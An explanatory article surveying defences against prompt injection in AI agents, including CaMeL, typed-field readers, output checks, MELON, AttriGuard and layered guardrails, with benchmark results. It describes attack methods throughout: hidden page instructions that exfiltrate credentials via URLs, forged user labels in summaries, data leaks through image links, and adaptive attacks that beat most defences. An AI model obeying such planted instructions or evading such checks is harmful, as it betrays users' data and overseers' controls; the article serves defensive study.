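A model can send out stolen text by putting it in the address of a page it requests, an image the program loads, or a link the user clicks. A tool that opens any address the model writes therefore provides two of the three capabilities, reading untrusted content and sending data out. If the assistant can also read the user's files, it has all three. Willison reports a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which a web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The model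 collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harms other than theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

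An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. At a minimum, its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe". He objected because an agent can do damage without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers anything that matters to the user's security, so an agent without such access can change things only where the changes do no serious harm, such as in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

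Ayzenberg's clarification matters for the batch pipeline:

| Deployment | Reads untrusted text | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or sends data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Yes | No | No, if the program shows the answer as plain text without images or links |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch pipeline | Yes | Only if something important relies on the database | Yes, it writes records |

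A pipeline that fills a private spreadsheet with hotel ratings satisfies the rule. If the same pipeline sets prices in a live shop, it has all three properties, even though it holds no secrets and the lethal trifecta therefore doesn't apply.

An assistant that reads web pages has to give up either access to the user's files and logged-in accounts, by browsing in a sandbox, or the ability to contact anyone without approval. If it keeps access to the files, it also must not make up web addresses. Meta's example is a travel assistant that visits only addresses returned by trusted sources. An assistant can also browse first and open private files later in the same session, provided that the program cuts off outside communication before the switch and never restores it, because any planted instruction would still be in the context window and could take effect once communication returned.

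### One request through three designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a hotel's email address on its website and send the hotel the arrival time from the user's calendar. The website contains a planted instruction to send the whole calendar to a stranger. An ordinary agent chooses each step with the page in its context, so the instruction can cause it to add steps.

In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything. For example, it may plan to fetch a page, look up the arrival time and send one email. The page can't add a call to this list, but if the model fills in the email's recipient and text after reading the page, an instruction hidden in the page can still influence both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but an instruction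 hidden in a calendar entry could change the whole message.

The *dual-model* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives the reading and the acting to different models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools but never reads the page, while an isolated reader reads the page and has no tools. The hotel request takes four steps:

1. The privileged model asks the reader for the email address on the page.
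2. An ordinary program stores the reader's answer under a name, such as $ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with $ADDRESS as the recipient and the arrival time as the text.
4. The program replaces the name with the stored address and sends the email.

The privileged model handles only the name, so it never sees the attacker's text. The planted instruction can't add a tool call, but it can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the arrival time then goes to that address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of the same weakness, in which the isolated reader copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

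*CaMeL* closes part of this gap by tracking where each value came from. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, a privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, and an isolated reader handles the untrusted data. An interpreter, the program that runs the plan, then checks security rules before each tool call. The plan is itself a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the hotel request, it might look like this:

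```
page    = fetch(hotel_website)
address = reader("the hotel's email address", page)
time    = calendar.arrival_time()
send_email(address, time)
```

Write *S(v)* for the sources of a value *v*. A value that the program computes from two others inherits the sources of both:

S(f(a, b)) = S(a) ∪ S(b).

Here the web page is one source of the address, and the private calendar is one source of the time. A sensible rule would let private data go only to recipients whose addresses came from the user or the address book. The interpreter would then block this email even if the page gave the hotel's real address, because it can't distinguish that address from a forged one. A user who knew the address could avoid this by including it in the request.

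Tracking can also miss information that leaks through a program's branches. Suppose a program sends the word "yes" if the calendar contains a medical appointment and "no" if it doesn't. Both words are part of the program, so neither is tracked as coming from the calendar, but the recipient still learns whether there is an appointment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels which follow the data but not the branches aren't enough for every plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES, a similar system, leaves this channel open by design.

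Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. *Map-reduce* is the best suited to a batch pipeline. A separate reader handles each page and returns something simple, such as a number, and ordinary code combines the results. In this design, the real page that told hiring software to deduct points from every other candidate would not affect those candidates, because the reader handling that page never handles their records. The *action-selector* pattern lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions but never see the results, so it can't be used for summaries. *Context minimisation* deletes the user's text from the context once the model has turned it into a query, in case the user pasted in something hostile.

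### Answers too small to hold an instruction

A privileged model that is given only the name of a value can't base a decision on it. To choose the cheapest of three hotels, for example, it needs the prices. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by letting the model that reads pages pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list.

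A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a rating from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits. An instruction of 100 characters takes 800 bits as plain text. A long list of numbers could still encode a message, so Jacob and colleagues also limit list length.

They tested the idea on three tasks, with and without the defence:

| Task | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
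|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0.0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

In the shopping task, the reader scored each customer review on how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often because a list of suspicious lines and a bug category leave out much of the explanation in a written report. Jacob and colleagues needed a lot of trial and error to find a workable set of fields for the bug-fixing task.

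*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to browsing. A program replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask an isolated reader a question about any placeholder, but must specify the type of answer it expects. The reader can return free text only if the user approves it. On ten purpose-built websites, three frontier models completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no attack succeeded.

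However, the method assumes that the site's owner is honest, because text that the owner wrote goes straight to the agent. In the Common Crawl search, most planted instructions came from site operators. Few of those instructions would harm a shopping agent, but site operators also publish scam pages. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using the method on a list of trusted sites and other defences elsewhere. On an unknown site, a user can treat the entire page as untrusted and give it to the isolated reader.

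### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Later reruns support the security claim but not the performance claim. *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026), *AutoDojo* (2026) and *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) all compare CaMeL with newer defences on AgentDojo's tasks.

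| Rerun of CaMeL | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 attacks | 29.9% |
| *Kairos*, two models | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38.0% and 40.4% |
| *AutoDojo*, five models | At most 1.8% | 26.3% to 52.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues, two models | 0.7% and 0.0% | 30.3% and 29.1% |

The two models Xiong and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, completed 67.4% and 87.3% of the tasks without a defence, so CaMeL cut the number of tasks they completed by more than half. *SecureClaw* also tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a permission policy but lets the agent plan as it goes. Progent let 3.8% of attacks through and completed 60.8% of the tasks, twice as many as CaMeL.

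The only clearly open-weight model among these is DeepSeek-v4-Flash in *AutoDojo*. With CaMeL, it appears to have completed about 39% of the tasks, while fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. That is in the middle of the range, so CaMeL doesn't seem to depend on a closed model. DeepSeek-v4-Flash is far too large for a laptop, though, and neither *AutoDojo* nor *SecureGARD* tested CaMeL with a model known to have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

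CaMeL loses so many tasks partly because the privileged model has to write a complete program without seeing any of the data. This gets harder as the task becomes less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a whole computer and reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Xiong and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, a test with unfamiliar tools and changing conditions. No attack succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because CaMeL didn't complete a single task with either model.

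### SecureGARD

SecureGARD lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against rules that a program applies. It first translates the call into a general action, such as sending an email, and looks up the facts that must hold before that action. Let *R* be the required facts and *K* the facts that the program has verified so far. The missing facts are

M = R \ K.

If the action exceeds what the user's request allows, the program blocks it. If the action is allowed but *M* isn't empty, the call waits while the agent looks for the missing evidence. Otherwise, the call goes ahead.

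In one example, the user wants to send a payroll file to Dora, and an email contains a false address for her with a claim that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD's rules don't accept a claim in an email as verification, so the program holds the call to send the file while the agent looks Dora up in the contacts. The addresses don't match, and the program blocks the outgoing email. Xiong and colleagues started with a small set of rules and had a language model propose more from training runs. They accepted 24 new rules after several checks and froze the set before testing.

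| Defence in AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Qwen3.8-Flash: attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 87.3% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 45.3% | 2.5% | 67.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.3% | 57.3% | 0.4% | 65.7% |
| SecureGARD | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

Xiong and colleagues then ran AgentDojo with five different models and the same rules. No attack succeeded against any of them, and when there was no attack, the agents completed between 23.4% and 61.4% of tasks, depending on the model. The software outside the model evidently provided the protection, and the choice of model mainly affected how useful the agent was. This is encouraging for people with small models, who could accept an agent that fails at some tasks more easily than an unsafe one. But the rules also limit what a good model can do. Qwen3.8-Flash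 led GPT-4o-mini by 20 percentage points without a defence, but by less than three points with SecureGARD.

Besides blocking tool calls, SecureGARD edits what tools return before the agent sees it, and it did so in 421 of the 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs, and the rules stopped or delayed such an action in 13. No attack achieved its whole goal, but in 26 runs an action that served the attacker went ahead. When Xiong and colleagues removed the rule that ties every change to the user's original goal, the attack success rate rose from zero to 1.7%, compared with 27.3% without any defence.

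Xiong and colleagues also repeated the test with four random seeds and saw no successful attack in 1,908 runs. If these runs were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.16% with 95% confidence. But the runs reuse the same 477 standard attacks, none of them designed to get around SecureGARD, and Xiong and colleagues say that zero observed successes is no guarantee.

### OpenClaw's settings for small models

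Most people who run a local assistant won't install a research system, but they can change its permissions. Security engineers call the general idea least privilege: each program gets only the access it needs for its task. OpenClaw's documentation applies it to small models with these recommendations:

- Run every session in a sandbox.
- Give the model read-only tools and as little access to files as possible.
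- Turn off web search, page fetching and the browser, unless the user tightly controls what comes in.
- Use strict lists of what the assistant may do and whom it may talk to.

These settings would stop a small model from reading the web at all. OpenClaw's workaround is a separate reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, which summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. In the safest version, an ordinary program fetches the page, so the reader doesn't need a tool for opening URLs.

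Some of OpenClaw's defaults work against this advice. Sandboxing is off by default, and without it the assistant's commands normally run directly on the host computer. Agents can also message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair, so a hijacked page-reading agent could contact any other agent. OpenClaw starts a separate conversation for each incoming Gmail message, but the agent handling the message keeps all of its tools.

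OpenClaw's sandbox runs tool calls in containers, which are closed-off environments on the same machine. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* quotes OpenClaw's warning that this is "not a perfect security boundary". More fundamentally, a sandbox controls which files and connections a program can use, but not what it sends over a permitted connection. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a planted instruction can make an agent that is allowed to send email put sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

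### How a summary can carry an instruction onward

The weak point in OpenClaw's reader arrangement is the summary, because it is free text. A hijacked reader can copy the attacker's instruction into the summary, and the main agent, which has tools, will read it. Even a reader that works perfectly could cause the same problem by accurately reporting the instructions on the page.

The closest measurement is of a different kind of summary, which coding agents write when a conversation fills their context window and then continue from. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) studied nine such agents. Before summarizing, five of them turn the conversation into one long text with written labels for the user and the tools. An attacker can forge a user label in a web page, and the summary then records the attacker's words as something the user said. This worked 87% to 100% of the time in those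 five agents and never in the other four, which store each message's role separately from its text.

The forged words often reached the summary in those four agents too, but there the summary attributed them to a document. Keeping the source attached is necessary but not sufficient, because the main agent may still follow an instruction that is labelled as coming from a document. The attacks worked on summaries by frontier models, so a larger reader wouldn't have prevented them. A rule in the prompt against following instructions in the conversation stopped only 13% to 25% of the forgeries. A program that compared the summary with the user's real messages caught 77% of them and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content.

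Typed fields avoid most of the problem. For a hotel page, the reader could return the price as a number, breakfast as true or false, and the reviews' overall opinion as a score from 0 to 10. The main agent can then compare hotels without reading a sentence from the page. Email addresses and names are still text, but the program can store them under labels that the main agent uses without seeing the contents, as in the dual-model pattern. If the user wants a prose summary, the program can show it on screen and keep it out of the main agent's context.

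### A small model as the isolated reader

The isolated role suits a small model better than the privileged one. The task is short, such as finding a price on one page, and doesn't require a plan with dozens of steps. If the model obeys a planted instruction, the worst it can do is return a wrong value. Small models obey 8% of planted instructions on plain text, which would be alarming in an assistant with access to email but in an isolated reader means at most about eight corrupted records for every 100 hostile pages. The reader can also run on the user's own machine at low cost, and an adapter such as Meta SecAlign can reduce how often it obeys planted instructions.

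The privileged model needs to be more capable than the reader, because it has to plan the task and send the reader the right questions. When Nikolić and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 4.6 in this role, the cost per task fell. Pairing a small local reader with a larger privileged model therefore looks sensible, and the privileged model never needs to read the page.

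The evidence for this combination is indirect. Nikolić and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reader in all their tests, Jacob and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the CaMeL runs in *Kairos* used the same model in both roles. None of these tests shows how often a 4B reader would misread an ordinary price or choose the wrong category. A user can check this by running the reader on 50 familiar pages and comparing its fields with the correct ones.

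### What isolation can't stop

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes hijacking an agent's workflow from manipulating its outcome. In a workflow hijack, the attacker makes the agent do something new, such as opening a settings page and sending off private data. In outcome manipulation, the agent still does what the user asked, but the attacker steers its choice, for example towards a counterfeit product. Isolation can prevent the first kind of attack completely, but not the second, because a typed field can still contain false information.

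The attacker may not need to plant an instruction, because a model that reads a page accurately will still report a false price from it. *ClawSafety* (2026) found that direct orders in web pages failed against agents running on frontier models, but plausible false warnings could succeed. Meta and Jacob et al. both say that their methods don't protect against misinformation.

Combining several sources helps if most of them are honest. Suppose nine reviews of a hotel each deserve a score of 8, and an attacker gets the model that reads them to return 0 for one. The average falls to 7.1, but the median, the middle score when sorted, stays at 8. The shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built uses the median for this or a similar reason. To change the median, the attacker would have to control five of the nine reviews, which is harder than planting one instruction but not very hard on a site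 where anyone can post.

A summariser that reads a single page has no other sources to compare the page with. Isolating the summariser adds little protection because it already has no access to tools or private data.

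## Checking the model's output before it is shown or acted on

Isolating the model that reads web pages limits what it can reach, but its answer still goes to a screen, a database or a program that carries out an action. Output checking means inspecting the answer before that happens. For example, an output check could inspect an email the model has drafted and refuse to send it, whereas taking away the model's email tool is a limit set in advance. The software company Red Hat recommends treating a model's output as untrusted until it has been validated, however well the model was trained.

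Ordinary code can check some properties of an answer with certainty, such as whether it is a number. Text on a web page can't change how the code performs the check, so it makes sense to use code wherever possible. Deciding whether an email serves the user's request requires judgement from another model or a person.

### Forcing the answer into a fixed form

A schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values each field may take. Schema validation compares the finished answer with this list and rejects anything that doesn't fit. Constrained decoding applies the same rules while the model is writing. Before each token, the program works out the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

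p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w),

where *v* is in *A* and the sum covers every *w* in *A*.

Suppose a pipeline needs a price, but a planted instruction has made the model 92% likely to begin a sentence of praise. The digit 1 has a probability of 6% and the digit 9 has 2%. If the pipeline allows only digits, their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, and the model writes a number.

If a program forces the model to output a number, the database won't show that the model was about to write something else, such as a sentence prompted by the web page. Letting the model write freely and validating its output afterward would reject the sentence and draw attention to the page. People who run their own model could get both a valid format and a warning by restricting the output and recording how much probability the program discards, although a confused model would produce the same warning sign.

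A schema also needs a value for missing information, or the model will have to invent a price for a page that doesn't give one. To diagnose a rejected answer, the program shouldn't send it to a model that can use tools, because that model would then read the text the schema had blocked.

### A price field in the extraction pipeline

Suppose the pipeline extracts room prices and a hotel charges £120. The program checks that the model's output is a number, that it is from 20 to 2,000, and then that it appears in the part of the page people can see (source verification).

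| Model's answer | Must be a number | Must be from 20 to 2,000 | Must appear in the visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence praising the hotel | Stopped | – | – |
| 1 | Passes | Stopped | – |
| 95, which is nowhere on the page | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| 80, from hidden text | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| 70, from an expired offer further down | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 60, which the owner displays but doesn't honour | Passes | Passes | Passes |

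Requiring the model to output a number prevents it from passing on an instruction but not from giving a wrong price, as with an isolated reader's typed fields. Source verification catches invented prices, and it also catches prices hidden in the HTML if the program compares the answer with only the visible text. The program has to recognise that "£1,299.00" and 1299 are the same number.

Short values are harder to verify. A rating of 8 will probably match something on any long page, such as a date or a phone number. The pipeline can ask the model for the whole sentence containing the rating and check that it appears on the page word for word. Values that don't appear on the page, such as the overall mood of the reviews, can't be verified this way.

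To catch the last two prices in the table, the program needs information from elsewhere, such as yesterday's price or the price on another booking site. A drop from £120 to £60 may be a genuine sale, so the program should set the record aside for review instead of deleting it.

### Links, images and generated code

Private data can leak through the address of a link or image, so the simplest precaution is to display the answer as plain text. A program that needs some formatting must remove links and images in every notation its display supports, including bare web addresses that the display would automatically turn into links.

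If the model's output may include only links that were already on the page, information can still leak through the model's choice of links. An attacker could put 40 image addresses on a page, one for each digit in each of four positions, and get the model to leak a four-digit code by repeating four of them. A list of permitted websites is safer, as long as none of those sites redirects visitors elsewhere or shares its visitor records.

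OpenClaw removes leaked internal tags, such as fragments of tool calls, from replies just before delivering them. This keeps internal details out of the chat, but it has no effect on tool calls that have already run.

Code that a model writes needs a different check. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guards from Meta that includes CodeShield, a scanner that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. A quick first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of cases, and a more thorough one takes about 300 milliseconds. In a test on 50 pieces of model-written code per programming language, 96% of CodeShield's alarms were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code.

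CodeShield therefore missed about a fifth of the insecure code, even though nobody wrote that code to evade it. *The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025), the Quesma article on gpt-oss-20b, recommends scanning all generated code for dangerous function calls. But one of the article's two attacks makes the model assemble the function's name from pieces, so a scanner that only searches for the name would miss it.

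### Comparing an action with the user's request

An assistant's tool call can be valid and still serve an attacker, so several checks use a language model to judge whether the user's request explains the action.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a check with three steps:

1. A model lists every instruction in the user's messages. It then does the same for the agent's plans and for whatever the tools return, including web pages.
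2. It scores from 0 to 1 how much each new instruction or tool call contributes to each of the user's instructions, and the program adds up the scores.
3. If the total is zero, the program blocks the tool call or flags the instruction, and reminds the agent what the user wanted.

If the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob, that action should score zero. The threshold is lenient, since any action that scores above zero is allowed. The check may be slow on a laptop. Each instruction gets its own scoring step, so a recipe with twelve instructions would need about thirteen model calls before the agent could continue.

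In AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both agent and checker, Task Shield lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 69.1% to 73.2%, although Jia and colleagues ran each task only once. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in both roles, attack success fell from 8.4% to 1.0% and utility didn't change. The researchers still warn that weaker models may do worse as checkers, and they don't report how much overhead the checks add.

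AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses a model to check the agent's behavior after each action. The checking model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the new action. It doesn't receive the web page or any other tool output, because text planted there could hijack it too.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested this check on stored AgentDojo runs from ten models. With Llama 4 Maverick as the checker, attack success fell from 17.6% to 2.9% and utility from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding the larger Prompt Guard 2 detector lowered attack success to 1.8% and utility to 42.7%. The loss of utility might be smaller in live use, because agents in recorded runs couldn't recover from a false alarm by trying something else.

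Maverick is far too large for a laptop, and smaller checkers did much worse. In a separate test with 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, Maverick caught over 83% of the hijacked agents and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless cases, while Llama 3.2 1B and 3B raised so many false alarms that they had little practical use. On the AgentDojo runs, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B blocked attacks but also a lot of legitimate work, so their security scores alone don't show that they are useful checkers.

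A model may correctly flag an action for the wrong reason, as one printed example shows. The user wanted to buy Halloween costumes, and a planted instruction made the agent list saved apartments instead. All six Llama models flagged the action. But the 1B model's explanation was about a search for product numbers rather than the action it had to judge, so it could easily have flagged a harmless product search too.

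### Running the task again without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted instruction and hardly at all on the user. If *u* is the user's request, *o* is everything the tools have returned and *a* is the next action, then after a successful attack

p(a | u, o) ≈ p(a | o).

MELON tests this by running the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The program stores the tool calls from this second run. If the agent proposes a closely similar call while working on the user's actual request, the program attributes the call to the page and stops the agent. In the hotel example, the second run wouldn't include the user's request to send an arrival time, but the agent might well still try to send the calendar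 to the stranger named on the page.

With GPT-4o, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 16.1% to 0.2%. Utility without an attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%, and the number of model calls roughly doubled. To compare the calls, the program also uses an OpenAI service, which a fully local set-up would have to replace.

If a defense stops the whole run when it detects an attack, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent can do so by triggering detection. Under the strongest of the four attacks, GPT-4o completed 32.9% of the users' tasks with MELON and 54.1% without it. Task Shield sends the agent a reminder and lets it continue, which may be why, in its tests, agents under attack completed more of the users' tasks with it than without it.

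MELON's effectiveness may also depend heavily on the model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest in which MELON lowered average attack success from 16.9% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 15.5% to 10.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. Zhu and colleagues had measured 1.3% on the same Llama model with a partly different set of attacks. *AttriGuard* also notes that this model often makes small errors in the format of its tool calls. These errors might keep MELON's two runs from matching, but neither team tested this explanation.

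AttriGuard, the method He and colleagues propose, changes the page and keeps the user's request. A second model rewrites the tool output to weaken anything that tells the agent what to do. The program then has the agent repeat its latest step with the rewritten text and the same history. If the agent no longer proposes the original tool call in some recognisable form, the program blocks that call. The table compares the results for agents on AgentDojo.

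| Check and agent | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% | – |
| AlignmentCheck, recorded runs | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% | 0.9 and 1.5 seconds for two example checks |
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | About twice the model calls |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B, by He and colleagues | 15.5% → 10.5% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 14 → 29 seconds per task |
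| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 14 → 41 seconds per task |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3 8B, two attacks | 10.9% and 17.1% → 0.0% | 35.3% → 32.4% | – |

Only the last row has an agent known to be small, Llama 3 8B. It covers only banking and workplace chat because, in the other two settings, the model often failed at the attacker's task even when the researchers gave it that task directly. GPT-4.1-mini did the rewriting, although He and colleagues say lightweight open-source models can do about as well.

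All of these checks have trouble when the user tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, for example, an attacker who can edit the list can add a task. MELON wrongly stopped nine harmless AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, and all nine were requests of this sort. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks. The tests by He and colleagues excluded such cases.

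Checks on tool calls also don't protect a summariser, because it outputs only text. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 succeeded through the agent's words, for example by getting it to recommend an expensive purchase.

### A second look by a smaller model

Migdal proposes having a much smaller and simpler model check only the final output for policy violations. The article doesn't report testing this. In its example, a small model detects a dangerous function call in generated code, but an ordinary scanner can find the same function name faster and can't be manipulated by the text it scans. The proposal is more interesting for violations that no simple rule can detect.

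The AlignmentCheck results suggest that small models do badly at judging a long series of actions. They may do better with narrower questions. The security company SRLabs found that when several models searched the same code for vulnerabilities, even a much smaller second model caught additional flaws. Gemma 4, for instance, was good at matching patterns line by line in a limited set of files. But a check that runs before every action has to be right far more often than such a search, where a missed flaw or a false alarm does little harm because someone reviews the findings.

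A checker can answer a question such as "Did the user name this recipient?" from the request and the recipient's address alone. It never sees the page, and the program can use constrained decoding to limit its answer to yes or no, so an attacker has little room to influence the result. This is probably the best use for a weak checker, although none of these studies measured how often a 1B or 4B model answers such questions correctly.

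The attacker's instructions can still reach the checker if the output contains text from the page. For example, a hijacked model could copy a sentence from the page into an email, instructing the checker to approve it. AlignmentCheck has the same weakness, because an agent may repeat the page's words in its reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore recommend scanning the checker's input with Prompt Guard first. Showing the checker only the recipient and the tool's name avoids the problem but leaves the email's contents unchecked.

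This problem has no good solution for summaries. A checker can detect that the summary left out the complaints only by reading the hotel page, which exposes it to the same instruction as the summariser.

### Human approval

An assistant can also show a proposed action to the user and wait for permission. None of the studies of Task Shield, AlignmentCheck, MELON or AttriGuard measured how often people reject a hijacked action, so their results don't show whether a person would do better than a checking model.

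The number of approval requests is likely to matter. Someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day, each with five tool calls, would have to approve 100 actions a day, or 36,500 a year. By the time an attacker caused one of those actions, the user might be used to clicking "yes". He and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation only when the automatic check flags an action. At MELON's false-alarm rate, 20 harmless tasks a day would produce about two requests. However, the user would not be asked about attacks that the check missed.

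He et al. warn that a hijacked agent can invent a convincing justification for its action. The approval request should therefore show the user the exact recipient, files and message, taken directly from the tool call, and not the agent's own description of them.

Under OpenClaw's approval rules for commands, a permission can easily cover more than the user intended. A user who allows the assistant to run Python has in effect allowed it to run any program it can write. An optional setting makes OpenClaw ask again when the code is part of the command itself. If the user uses a list of permitted commands, OpenClaw always requires a review or explicit approval for multi-line text fed directly into a command. A user who can't read code would still have trouble deciding whether to approve it.

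A batch pipeline that processes a million pages produces too many records for a person to check each one, but it can flag for review those that fail a range check or differ sharply from the previous day's. If one record in a thousand is flagged, the reviewer has 1,000 prices to compare with the original pages.

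## How combined guardrails fare against attackers who adapt

None of these guardrails stops every planted instruction while leaving the model fully useful, so most practical advice is to combine several. OpenClaw tells its users to treat the choice of model as the "first and cheapest layer" and to add tool limits, command approvals and sandboxing. Combining layers can help because one may catch an attack that another misses. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail on different attacks.

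### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a program screens pages with a detector, passes them to a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and checks every tool call before carrying it out. Each layer, tested alone, lets through 10% of attacks. The share that gets past all three is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is the share of attacks that beat the detector, p₂ is the share of those that also beat the model, and p₃ is the share of what remains that beats the tool check.

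If the failures are independent, all three rates are 10% and P is 0.1%. If the same attacks get past all three layers, p₂ and p₃ are 100% and P is 10%, so the second and third layers add nothing. P could also be lower than 0.1%, because an instruction forceful enough to sway the model may be easy to detect, while one gentle enough to get past the detector may have no effect on the model.

Even a 0.1% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying, because 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. At a 10% success rate, seven attempts give a better than even chance. False alarms also add up across layers. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pages, and they err on different pages, together they block about 3%.

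The 10% figure is also an average over the texts in a test set, but an attacker doesn't pick texts at random. If 0.1% of a million possible texts get past all three layers, the attacker needs to find only one of those 1,000.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. With the adapted attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

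Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection:

- two changes to the prompt, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text;
- two trained defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign;
- four detectors, namely Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor;
- two hidden checks, MELON and Data Sentinel, which is a trained version of the test that asks a model to repeat a secret word.

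The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. One used gradients to improve its attacks, and another was a language model that learned to write better attacks from the scores it received. A third was a search program that used a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The team chose the attackers it expected to work best against each defence, so readers can't use the results to rank the defences.

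The attacker that learned from a score succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, and its success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also bypassed Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

The search program attacked the other eight defences in 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The left half shows ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and the right half shows the same model with Meta SecAlign's training, so most rows on the right combine two layers. "Tries" is the median number before the first success, counting only cases where the search succeeded.

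| Added defence | Llama 3.3 70B: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tries | Meta SecAlign 70B: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Repeated request | 25% | 100% | 17 | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 6% | 94% | 61 |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 0% | 64% | 93 |
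| Prompt Guard 2 | 35% | 99% | 22 | 4% | 95% | 53.5 |
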